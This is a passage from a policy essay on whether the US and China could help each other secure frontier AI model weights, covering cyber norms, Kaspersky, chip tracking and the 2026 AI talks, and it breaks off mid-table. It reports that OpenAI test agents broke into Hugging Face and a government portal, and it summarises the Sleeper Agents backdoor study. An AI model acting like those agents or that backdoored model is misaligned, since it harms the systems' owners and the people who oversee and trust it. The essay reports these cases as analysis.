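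The General Assembly set up a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, on 5 December 2025, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. The Mechanism held its first full session in July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary produced with AI tools and checked for accuracy, records concern about disruption to data centres and about AI that finds software flaws automatically. Some delegates also wanted the Mechanism not to repeat AI work done elsewhere in the UN.

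Global Partners Digital (2026) lists the next meetings for 7 to 11 December, when one group will discuss how new technology affects threats to critical infrastructure. States could easily raise sabotage of AI laboratories there, but theft would be harder to fit into the discussion.

A rule on spying has little chance in this forum, because the forum works by consensus and its members disagree about more basic matters. Russia and several other countries want new rules to be legally binding, while most Western states, led by the United States, want voluntary ones, according to Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии*. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* describes a clash in a General Assembly committee over a Russian draft that favoured a binding treaty.

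Many people who know how break-ins happen are also missing from the UN's work on cyber rules. Hakmeh and Kaspar (2026), in *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules*, report that objections kept out 50 of the 92 organisations that applied to take part. Russia alone objected to 43, including security companies and universities. Kommersant reports that European countries rejected some Russian applicants.

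### Obama and Xi forbid one kind of theft

The United States and China had already tried to go further than the UN norms. On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property, including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also agreed to cooperate on cybercrime. G20 leaders adopted similar wording that November.

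The pledge forbade stealing to help companies, so an agency could still take the same file for national security. That summer, American officials had discovered that hackers had stolen background-check records and other personal details of about 21.5 million people from the government's personnel office. James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, called China the leading suspect but said, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". He thought American agencies would have done the same if they could. The records would help Chinese intelligence rather than a Chinese company, so the pledge would not have covered the theft.

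American spies had taken company secrets too. In March 2014 newspapers reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into the network of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and obtained source code for its products. The agency wanted to learn about Huawei's links to the Chinese military and to spy on the people who used its equipment. If it did not pass the code to Huawei's American competitors, the operation would have been compatible with the later pledge. The operation is the closest known parallel to an American theft of Chinese model weights.

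The pledge required little change from Washington, because Obama had already ordered American agencies in January 2014 not to collect trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, although they could still collect them to protect national security. China had more to give up, since American prosecutors had charged five of its military officers with stealing from American companies. Washington was also threatening sanctions shortly before Xi's visit. The agreement shows that a state may promise under pressure to restrict its spies, which is different from restricting them to help a rival.

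### Why Chinese break-ins became rarer

In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it believed were based in China. The company found that the groups' successful break-ins had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge could not have started it.

Several other changes may explain the fall. The charges against the five officers in May 2014 showed that American investigators could identify individual hackers. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to sell their services to companies on the side. More of the work then seems to have moved to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. A company that counts the break-ins it detects cannot easily tell whether there were fewer thefts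 or the hackers hid them better.

The pledge may still have added to these pressures by giving Chinese leaders a reason to stop the crudest operations and American officials a promise to hold them to. But China never fully complied. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported an attempted break-in at an American company the day after the announcement, and more in the following weeks.

By November 2018 a senior NSA official had publicly said that China had broken the agreement. The next month the United States charged two men it linked to the Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign that reached companies in at least a dozen countries. American officials called the campaign a violation of the pledge, and China denied the accusation. The public evidence supports a temporary fall in detected break-ins but doesn't establish how much of the fall the agreement caused.

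### Where model weights would fall

Frontier weights are both trade secrets and national security assets, so a thief could have a commercial purpose, a military purpose or both.

| What happens | UN infrastructure norm | Obama-Xi pledge |
|---|---|---|
| An agency copies weights for a company that wants to build a competing product. | Not covered, because the service keeps running. | Forbidden. |
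| An agency copies weights to find software flaws for its own hackers. | Not covered, for the same reason. | Not covered, because the purpose is national security. |
| An agency copies weights for a military project at a private company. | Not covered, for the same reason. | Unclear, because the company may also use them commercially. |
| An agency deletes or alters weights. | Covered if the act is unlawful and the laboratory counts as critical infrastructure. | Not covered, because nobody steals anything. |
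| A gang steals weights without any state's help. | Not covered, although another norm encourages cooperation against criminals. | Not covered, although both sides promised to cooperate on cybercrime. |

The third case would probably be common. The companies that build commercial AI models also work for governments, and an engineer who has studied a stolen model for a military project will still know what they learned when they return to commercial work. A government could also claim a security purpose for almost any theft of a frontier model, and the victim would struggle to prove otherwise. That excuse would be much less believable for stolen solar panel designs.

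A wider ban on stealing weights for any purpose would avoid the argument about motives. But each government would have to give up something it may value highly, with little chance of checking whether its rival had done the same. The Obama-Xi pledge was hard to monitor even though stolen trade secrets sometimes reappear in products. An agency that ran a stolen model only on its own computers might leave no public evidence.

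### A rule against sabotage and non-state theft

The United States and China could instead apply the UN approach to AI. Each would promise not to damage, alter or disable the other's frontier models, or the computers that train and run them. Each would also promise not to help non-state thieves, and to act against any it learned were working from its territory. The agreement would not mention spying, so neither side would have to admit to it or give it up.

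Such a rule would avoid step 3 of the argument against cooperation, because neither government's spies would lose access. It could also make a crisis less dangerous. If an American model suddenly failed, a standing promise and a way to ask about the failure would give Washington some reason to check for an accident before blaming Beijing.

A laboratory can check part of the promise about sabotage for itself. It calculates a short code, called a cryptographic hash, from the finished weights and stores the code offline. Changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code, so recalculating it later and comparing the two would reveal tampering. The check doesn't detect copying, which leaves the code unchanged. It also works less well during training, when the weights change constantly and a saboteur could corrupt the training data instead.

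Some strategists would oppose a ban on sabotage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that the threat of sabotage could deter a state from trying to dominate the others through AI. A government that agreed would want to keep the threat, but it would also have to accept that its own laboratories were targets.

Spying is hard to tell from sabotage while an intruder is still inside a network. Access that lets someone copy a model's weights may also let them alter those weights. In 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had been inside some American infrastructure networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a conflict, because their behaviour did not look like ordinary spying. China denied involvement. A laboratory that found similar intruders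 would have to respond before it knew their purpose, so spying that the rule allows might still cause the crisis the rule was meant to prevent.

The promise about non-state thieves has a similar problem. In 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked for more than ten years both for their own profit and for China's Ministry of State Security. If such people stole a model, their government could say they had acted alone, or prosecute them while keeping a copy of the model. The rule would work better against groups that both governments wanted to stop, such as terrorists planning a biological attack.

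These rules would not make model weights harder to steal, and terrorists could still get them from a state that had copied them. To reduce that risk, each government could promise to guard any foreign model it holds as strictly as its own laboratories' best models, without saying whether it has one. Its rival could not inspect the copy, but a government that had stolen a model to gain an advantage would already have a strong reason to guard it.

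## Security products from a rival state: Kaspersky, Nvidia chips and Claude

Security products, unlike promises about hacking, can make model weights harder to steal, but only if the rival is willing to install them. The United States has banned antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and China has reportedly told its firms to stop using American security software, both without first publishing proof of a backdoor.

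### Why security tools attract suspicion

An antivirus program needs nearly unlimited access to a computer because it has to read the computer's files to find the malicious ones. It may send suspicious files to its maker for analysis. It also updates itself, often several times a day, to catch new malware, so a buyer who inspects the program may be running a different version the next day.

The maker also has to obey its own government. Russian and Chinese law can require companies to help their country's intelligence services, and American law can force communications companies to hand over foreigners' messages. The buyer therefore has to trust the company, its staff and its government for as long as the product stays installed.

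Governments have abused that trust. In 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970. The company sold rigged machines to many of its more than 120 government customers, and American and German spies read their messages for decades. The Soviet Union and China, the West's two main rivals, never bought the machines because they suspected the company of Western ties.

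### How NSA files reached Kaspersky

Kaspersky is a Moscow company whose antivirus software protected about 400 million people in 2017. That October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Russian government hackers had stolen NSA files in 2015 from the home computer of someone who worked for the agency, apparently after spotting the files through Kaspersky's software. The *New York Times* then reported that American officials had learned this from Israeli spies, who had broken into Kaspersky's network. The Israelis had watched Russian hackers use the company's software to search computers around the world for the code names of American intelligence programmes.

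Kaspersky gave a different account, saying that in 2014 its software had detected NSA-style hacking tools on an American computer. The owner had switched the antivirus off to install a pirated copy of Microsoft Office, which infected the machine with malware. When the owner switched it on again, the antivirus found an archive of hacking tools and uploaded it for analysis. An analyst saw source code and documents that looked classified, and the chief executive, Eugene Kaspersky, ordered staff to delete them. The company said it had not shared them with anyone, and that other hackers could have reached the computer through the malware.

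In both accounts, the files reached Kaspersky. In December 2017 an NSA employee, Nghia Hoang Pho, pleaded guilty to taking classified material home, and press reports identified him as the computer's owner. But neither the American nor the Israeli government has published evidence that Russian intelligence used the software, or that the company knew of any such use.

The allegation could be true even if Kaspersky was honest. Russian intelligence might have placed an agent on its staff or broken into its network, as the Israelis reportedly did. Kaspersky had announced in 2015 that sophisticated intruders had got in. A buyer's files are equally exposed whether or not the supplier is complicit, so the supplier's honesty is not enough to protect them.

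Even if Kaspersky was honest, it was a problem for the NSA. Its software correctly treated American hacking tools as malware, and in 2015 the company published a detailed study of the group behind them. Good antivirus software blocks spies as well as criminals, and it sends its maker samples of the spies' tools.

Kaspersky also helped the NSA at least once. *Politico* reported in 2019 that the company had passed on strange messages it received in 2016, which led investigators to Harold Martin, a contractor who had hoarded secret files at home. The agency could use this tip without installing Kaspersky's software.

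### The American bans of 2017 and 2024

In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security gave civilian federal agencies 90 days to start removing Kaspersky's products. The department cited the software's deep access, some company officials' ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law. Congress passed a wider government ban that December. Kaspersky sued, but an appeals court ruled in 2018 that the ban was a precaution rather than a punishment, so Congress did not have to show that the company had done anything wrong.

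In June 2024 the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software to anyone in the United States. New sales had to stop on 20 July and updates on 29 September. Kaspersky had offered to let an independent party verify its products, but the department decided that only a total ban would remove the risk.

Kaspersky's departure showed how much power software updates give a supplier. That September, many American customers found that Kaspersky's software had removed itself and installed another company's antivirus program, UltraAV. Kaspersky had announced a transfer, but some customers said nobody had warned them that it would happen automatically. A supplier that can replace a program this way could also install spyware.

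### Nvidia's H20 chip and the location bills

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had made the H20 for China, with reduced performance to satisfy American export rules. The regulator said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief argued a few days later that hackers could also use any secret control.

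The regulator also mentioned calls in Congress for location tracking. Members had indeed introduced the Chip Security Act that May to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to China. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Bill Foster, had told Reuters that he wanted chips not to start without a proper export licence. In August, Reuters reported that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

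The bill would require chipmakers to track where their advanced processors are and to notify the government if they suspect that prohibited users have them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspecting facilities, asking companies to attest to a chip's location, or having the chip answer signals. The last could work as follows:

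1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
3. The server measures the time *t* between sending the number and receiving the reply.
4. Nothing travels faster than light, whose speed is *c*, so the chip can be no further away than *d = ct/2*.

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It could be in Malaysia but not in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but not closer. The method fails if the smuggler can extract the chip's key and answer from Singapore.

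A buyer in China would worry that the chip has to communicate regularly with a server the seller trusts. If several servers measure the chip's distance, they can roughly locate it, so the US government might learn that a company's chips had moved to a military institute, even if nobody could read the data on them. The buyer also can't easily tell whether the software that answers the server could accept an order to shut down. A system that only confirmed whether the chip was in an approved area would reveal less, but the buyer would have to trust that it did nothing else.

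Nvidia has gradually accepted tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately the company could meet the requirements, but he had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. At the end of November the company said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its location technology.

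By early December 2026, the Senate had put the bill in its version of the annual defence bill, and congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final version, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the package. If it does, China's regulator will be able to cite an American legal requirement instead of a proposal, but that won't prove that the H20 had a backdoor in 2025.

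### What Anthropic hid in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI tool for programmers, did contain hidden code. Anthropic does not offer its products in China, but many Chinese programmers reach them through intermediaries. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* reports that a Reddit user discovered the tool had been checking for these users since version 2.1.91, released on 2 April 2026. The release notes did not mention the check.

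The code checked whether the computer used a Chinese time zone and whether its requests went through an address on a list. The list's 147 entries included Chinese AI laboratories and services that resell access to Claude, according to *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户* (杨, 2026). Claude Code hid the results in the date line it sent to the model with every request. If the time zone was Chinese, it changed the hyphens in the date to slashes. It also replaced the apostrophe in "Today's" with one of three near-identical characters, depending on what kind of address it had found. Counting the ordinary apostrophe, the four characters and two date formats allowed eight different messages.

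Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar confirmed the practice. He said it was an experiment launched in March to catch unauthorised resellers and prevent distillation, and that the next release would remove it. Bork reports in *China Warns of "Backdoor" in Claude Code* that Anthropic had recently accused Alibaba of distilling Claude through about 25,000 fake accounts and 28.8 million exchanges. Alibaba did not comment on the accusation.

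Alibaba reacted before the Chinese government did. On 2 July it told staff that Claude Code carried "back-door risks" and that they could not use it at work from 10 July, according to *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (Shen, 2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns. On 8 July China's National Vulnerability Database, which belongs to the ministry that collects companies' reports of software flaws, issued a warning about Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), a Tsinghua University article, says the database's finding prompted Alibaba's ban, but the dates rule this out.

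The notice said the tool could send "sensitive information", including users' locations and identity-related identifiers, to Anthropic's servers without their consent, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool*. It advised users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that people in China were never supposed to use the product. Anthropic told the news agency AFP that the mechanism checked the time zone and whether requests went through an unsupported region or a known problematic entity.

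Both sides were partly right. The mechanism secretly sent Anthropic some information about where users were and whom they worked with. But a backdoor normally means a hidden way into a system, and the published analyses describe a covert outgoing signal. Nobody has shown that Anthropic used it to take files or control computers. The discoverer worried more broadly that a company willing to hide one function in Claude Code, which can read files and run commands, could also hide a more harmful one.

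Location checks on chips and the code in Claude Code are both meant to keep American technology from people the seller does not want to have it, and both do so by reporting on the customer. A Chinese laboratory offered an American tool to protect its weights would have reason to expect similar reporting, even if the tool did keep criminals out.

### China's order to drop foreign security software

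By July 2026 China had turned against American security products in general. In January the authorities told Chinese companies to stop using software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including the firewall makers Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point, according to the Reuters report in Aaj TV's *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US, Israeli cybersecurity software* (2026). The authorities worried that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad.

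Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish how many companies had received the order. But Bloomberg saw a directive for organisations to replace the products with Chinese ones by the middle of the year, according to The Edge Singapore. Together, the reports make it likely that the order was real, though it is harder to tell whether companies obeyed it.

Like the American case against Kaspersky, China's reasoning relied on what a product could do and whose laws its maker had to follow. China could also cite evidence of American tampering, such as the NSA's probable backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. But it also has a commercial motive, because Chinese suppliers gain sales when companies remove foreign firewalls.

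A buyer might refuse even a product it trusts, because the supplier's government can cut off access. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two new Anthropic models. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it took both models offline worldwide until the department lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to Bork. A laboratory whose alarms depended on either model would have lost them for more than two weeks, and a government might impose the next restriction during a crisis.

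### What inspection can prove

Suppliers often respond to such fears by letting outsiders inspect their source code. Kaspersky opened a centre in Zurich in 2018 where governments and large customers could examine its code and updates. It also moved the processing of some customers' data to Switzerland, but neither step changed the American government's mind.

Britain inspected Huawei's equipment much more thoroughly. From 2010 a centre in Banbury, paid for by Huawei and overseen by British officials, studied what the company sold to British networks. It found many flaws, which officials blamed on poor engineering and not on the Chinese state. It also struggled to confirm that the code it had read was the code running in the equipment. In 2020 Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks anyway. American sanctions were about to force the company to use different chips, and the inspectors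 did not think they could vouch for equipment built with them.

Reproducible builds address one of Banbury's problems. Computers run a translated version of the source code, and small differences such as a time stamp usually make each translation unique. If developers remove these differences, a buyer can translate the inspected code and check that the result matches the supplier's program exactly. But a match doesn't show that the code is safe. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression program used with Linux, after noticing that logins took half a second too long. A contributor who had spent two years winning the maintainer's trust had hidden it in the official release, so a reproducible build of that release would have contained it too.

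The buyer can also avoid relying on a foreign supplier by making its own equipment to an open design. This is realistic for a simple device that limits outgoing data, but not for advanced AI chips, which very few companies can make.

| Remedy | What the buyer can establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Read the source code. | The program has no obvious hidden functions. | An apparent mistake may be deliberate, and the supplier may ship different code. |
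| Reproduce the build. | The program matches the code that the buyer read. | The code, or the tool that translates it, may still contain a backdoor. |
| Test each update before installing it. | The supplier cannot change the product without the buyer's knowledge. | The tests may miss something, and the delay leaves known flaws open. |
| Build the equipment locally to an open design. | The foreign supplier never handles the device. | The design may have a flaw that only its author knows, and a local worker may tamper with it. |

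Antivirus software is especially hard to inspect because legitimate rules can look like spying. After the *Wall Street Journal* reported that someone had used Kaspersky's products to search for terms such as "top secret", the company looked through its old detection rules. It found one written to detect malware that stole files with "secret" in their names, so the rule contained that word. An inspector would have had to know about the malware to judge whether the rule was legitimate.

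Inspecting a product's code also helps the inspecting country's spies. Reuters reported in 2017 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which wanted approval to sell its ArcSight software in Russia, had let a company working for the Russian defence ministry examine the code. The Pentagon used ArcSight to detect intruders. A reviewer looking for backdoors will also find ordinary flaws, which a rival's agency could use against everyone else who has the product. An American supplier that opened its code to reassure a Chinese laboratory might therefore weaken security at American laboratories that use the same tool.

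Outsiders can find some hidden functions without the supplier's help. Thereallo (2026), a pseudonymous researcher, found the date trick by taking apart the installed copy of Claude Code. But by then people had been using the tool with the hidden code for about three months, far longer than a thief may need to copy a model.

Companies sometimes accept protection from a rival country when they can run it on their own machines. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. According to Xiao, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai helped to contain them. Z.ai could not switch off a downloaded copy, and the user could disconnect it from the internet. But nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads source code. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained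 a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

A laboratory could rely less on a foreign device by connecting it in series with a domestic one. If a Chinese laboratory used an American device and a Chinese one that each limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, a thief who used a backdoor in the American device would still face the Chinese device's limit. The laboratory could also encrypt data before it reached the American device, which could then measure how much was leaving but not read it. Encryption works with a simple limiter but not with antivirus software, which has to read files to protect them.

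## The US-China talks on AI in 2026

A Chinese laboratory is unlikely to accept American help with its security, whether a device or only advice, unless the two governments have at least discussed the subject. In 2026 they began holding talks on AI, partly because both worry about terrorists and criminals using it. The talks are a chance to test step 4 of the argument against cooperation, the prediction that a state will not help a rival improve its security because the state's own spies would lose access.

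US and Chinese officials made little progress when they met in Geneva in May 2024. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the renewed push for talks to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found previously unknown software flaws.

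### Bessent's protocol

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in mid-May 2026. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on AI practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as MacCarthy and Schonander quote him. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

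Bessent's remark is the closest either government has publicly come to promising to help secure model weights, but it is vague. A terrorist group could gain access to a model by stealing its weights, opening an account under a false name, or downloading it if the developer has published it. Better weight security would prevent only the theft.

Restricting downloads would be difficult for China, because almost all its models are open-weight. A protocol that kept these models from non-state actors would have to stop Chinese developers from publishing them. MacCarthy and Schonander advise Washington not to press for this. They expect Beijing to see it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI in the name of safety, and note that the United States does not restrict its own open models.

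### A channel for incidents

The first session took place in September during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement in Yicai's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), Bessent said the two sides had agreed on an emergency hotline and wanted a common understanding of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape human control.

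Xi then visited Washington. The White House announced a dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua, China's state news agency, announced the same two things in *Urgent* (2026). The main difference was that the White House called AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. Neither announcement repeated Bessent's aim of keeping models away from non-state actors.

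Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The investor Stephen Wu asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether a stolen model would count as such an incident.

The owner of a stolen model might hesitate to report the theft. Suppose a gang copies the weights of an American model and offers them for sale. A warning to Beijing might help the Chinese police find the gang, but Chinese intelligence would also learn that a copy was on the market. Washington might prefer to look for the sellers alone first.

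The channel is more obviously useful when an AI system causes trouble that nobody ordered. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would convince the other that a similar break-in was not deliberate. A call about such an accident would not stop either side from spying, and neither do warnings about terrorist plots.

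### The Shenzhen summit and the November session

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries had agreed to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He was more cautious about another plan, saying "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

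Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person's involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The governments left the agreement out of their written statements after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

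Xinhua gave a more general account of the meeting, reporting that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI "under human control" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, though he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

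The next session of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the session took place or produced any result.

By early December the various measures had reached very different stages:

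| Measure | Where it stands | What the helper's spies would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of serious AI incidents | Both governments announced a channel in September, but its scope is unclear. | No access, though a warning may expose a source. |
| Human involvement in major military decisions | Bessent says the leaders agreed on this in Shenzhen. | Nothing. |
| Exchange of methods for testing models | Bessent said on 10 November that he expected it. | Very little, because a test measures what a model can do and does not guard the file. |
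| Practices that keep models from non-state actors | Bessent promised a protocol in May, but the later announcements do not mention one. | Some access, if the practices include security against theft. |
| Help in securing model weights | None of these announcements mentions it. | Possibly a lot, depending on the help. |

### What the Brookings-Tsinghua essays propose

American and Chinese experts had already discussed non-state actors in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Four participants published their views in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*. They apparently wrote before the Beijing summit, since one of them urges the governments to revive their talks.

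Kyle Chan makes three proposals:

1. The two countries could agree on safety guidelines for releasing models, including limits on answers about hacking and about chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise malicious users could look for whichever country's models had the weakest limits, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage".
2. They could share information on people who try to misuse models, including their prompts, their patterns of behaviour and possibly their identities.
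3. They could set up formal and informal hotlines, so that a group that attacked one country while posing as the other could not start a wider crisis.

The second proposal could work without anyone improving their security. If Anthropic banned a user who was seeking help with a pathogen, that person might turn to a Chinese model. If Anthropic shared the pattern of the user's questions, the Chinese developer could watch for it. Sharing would reveal something about what Anthropic can detect, and Anthropic would have to remove any dangerous details from the examples.

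The guidelines would depend much more on the security of the weights. Shared limits would work best on models that developers keep private and guard well, because anyone who has a model's weights can remove those limits.

Qi Haotian broadly agrees with Chan and sets three conditions for cooperation. It should deal with specific dangers, such as break-ins at hospitals or the design of pathogens, without requiring agreement on politics. It should proceed in small steps, so that each side can build confidence "without excessive political or security exposure". And it should not hold back legitimate development, especially in poorer countries. Qi suggests starting with similar safety practices in both countries, limited technical exchanges and joint discussion of hypothetical crises.

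Security advice could meet the first two conditions if it were shared in small pieces. For example, American experts might explain how to detect disloyal staff without asking for any Chinese employee's name. Qi's third condition is harder to reconcile with strict security, because SL5 makes a model difficult for ordinary customers to use.

Zheng Lefeng thinks the United States and China cannot solve the problem alone. The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons relied on controlling scarce materials, on making governments responsible for what happened in their territory, and on wide agreement that nuclear terrorism was unacceptable. AI is cheaper and more widely available, so Zheng wants Washington and Beijing to agree to forbid a few uses and then take that list to the United Nations.

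Zheng considers non-state misuse easier to discuss than military or economic affairs because it is mainly a technical matter with little bearing on the balance of power. That is reasonable for limits on a model's answers but less convincing for the security of its weights, since a rival that can no longer copy the leading model may fall further behind.

The fourth writer, Michael O'Hanlon, supports Chan's ideas but doubts they will be enough while the major powers use advanced technology against each other. He notes that AI lacks the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear arms control easier, and that nobody has found a way to verify compliance with the treaty banning biological weapons. He proposes a settlement between China and Taiwan, which would be harder to reach than an agreement on AI security. None of the four essays considers whether better security would keep out either country's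 spies.

### How much the talks should attempt

American experts disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines on several dangers, including model theft. If that red line covered theft by governments as well as by criminals, both countries would have to agree not to steal the models their spies may want most.

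MacCarthy and Schonander consider both ideas too ambitious for now. They want government specialists to meet regularly and exchange methods, without either side having to give something up. Each government would then do what it thought sensible for its own reasons. They cite the 2024 statement by Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which each side supported regardless of what the other did.

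Their list of possible topics includes ways to keep models inside safe environments and to "harden attack surfaces", or protect the points where an intruder might get in. This comes close to helping secure model weights. An American official could describe a method to Chinese colleagues, who would be free to use it or ignore it. But even without a bargain, American spies would lose some access if the advice worked.

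The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, holds that neither side need share model parameters or core technology. This position would leave room for advice on securing models, because an expert can explain how to guard a file of parameters (the model's weights) without seeing it or handing over another. It might rule out advice that depends on knowing exactly how a laboratory trains its models.

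The talks could also help people who mainly want to watch the other side. If Chinese officials explained which tests a model must pass before release, Americans would learn what Beijing fears and how well it understands its own models. Siegfried Hecker's 1994 visit to the weapons institute at Mianyang gave Americans a similar opportunity. Regular meetings might therefore replace some of the monitoring that better security would prevent, but they would not replace a stolen copy of the model, and officials can leave out whatever they want to hide.

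### Why help with weights is absent

Neither government has so far publicly offered to help secure the other's weights, which is consistent with step 4. But the announcements do not establish that espionage is the reason, and none of the officials and experts in these accounts says it is.

Trump has given a different reason for sharing little. After the September summit, he said the United States led China by at least a year and added, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He was speaking about AI in general and did not mention security advice. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the US lead also makes him more willing to approve talks, but still considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

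Domestic politics is another obstacle. Triolo calls giving China access to the latest American models "politically radioactive". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, which Chinese institutions could have used to find flaws in their own systems. The refusal is weak evidence for step 4, because a company made it and because Mythos can also help its user break into other people's systems.

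The wider relationship has also been tense. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. According to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* (2026), China's commerce ministry complained on 1 December about these rules and about American sanctions on the Chinese AI industry over alleged theft of trade secrets, which it called baseless. An American official who proposed helping Chinese laboratories with security that month would have struggled to win support in Congress, even if no spy agency had objected.

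China may soon have more models to guard. By early December, Beijing had proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained with sensitive data, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). If the controls stopped developers from publishing the weights of such models, terrorists and American spies would have to steal them instead of downloading them. Washington would then have a stronger reason to want Chinese laboratories secure, but helping to secure them would also make it harder for its own spies to get the models.

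Public statements may never show whether spy agencies blocked security help, because a government is unlikely to admit that it wants to keep stealing from the other country. Better evidence would be a participant's account of a specific offer, such as one to share the security measures up to SL3, and of who objected to it.

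## Which kinds of security help reveal little to a rival

A government could help a rival guard its AI models in ways that range from publishing a document to sending inspectors. Its officials would want to know how much each would reveal about their own defences, how much they would learn about the rival's, and how much it would obstruct their own spies.

| Form of help | What the giver reveals | What the giver learns | How much it obstructs the giver's spies |
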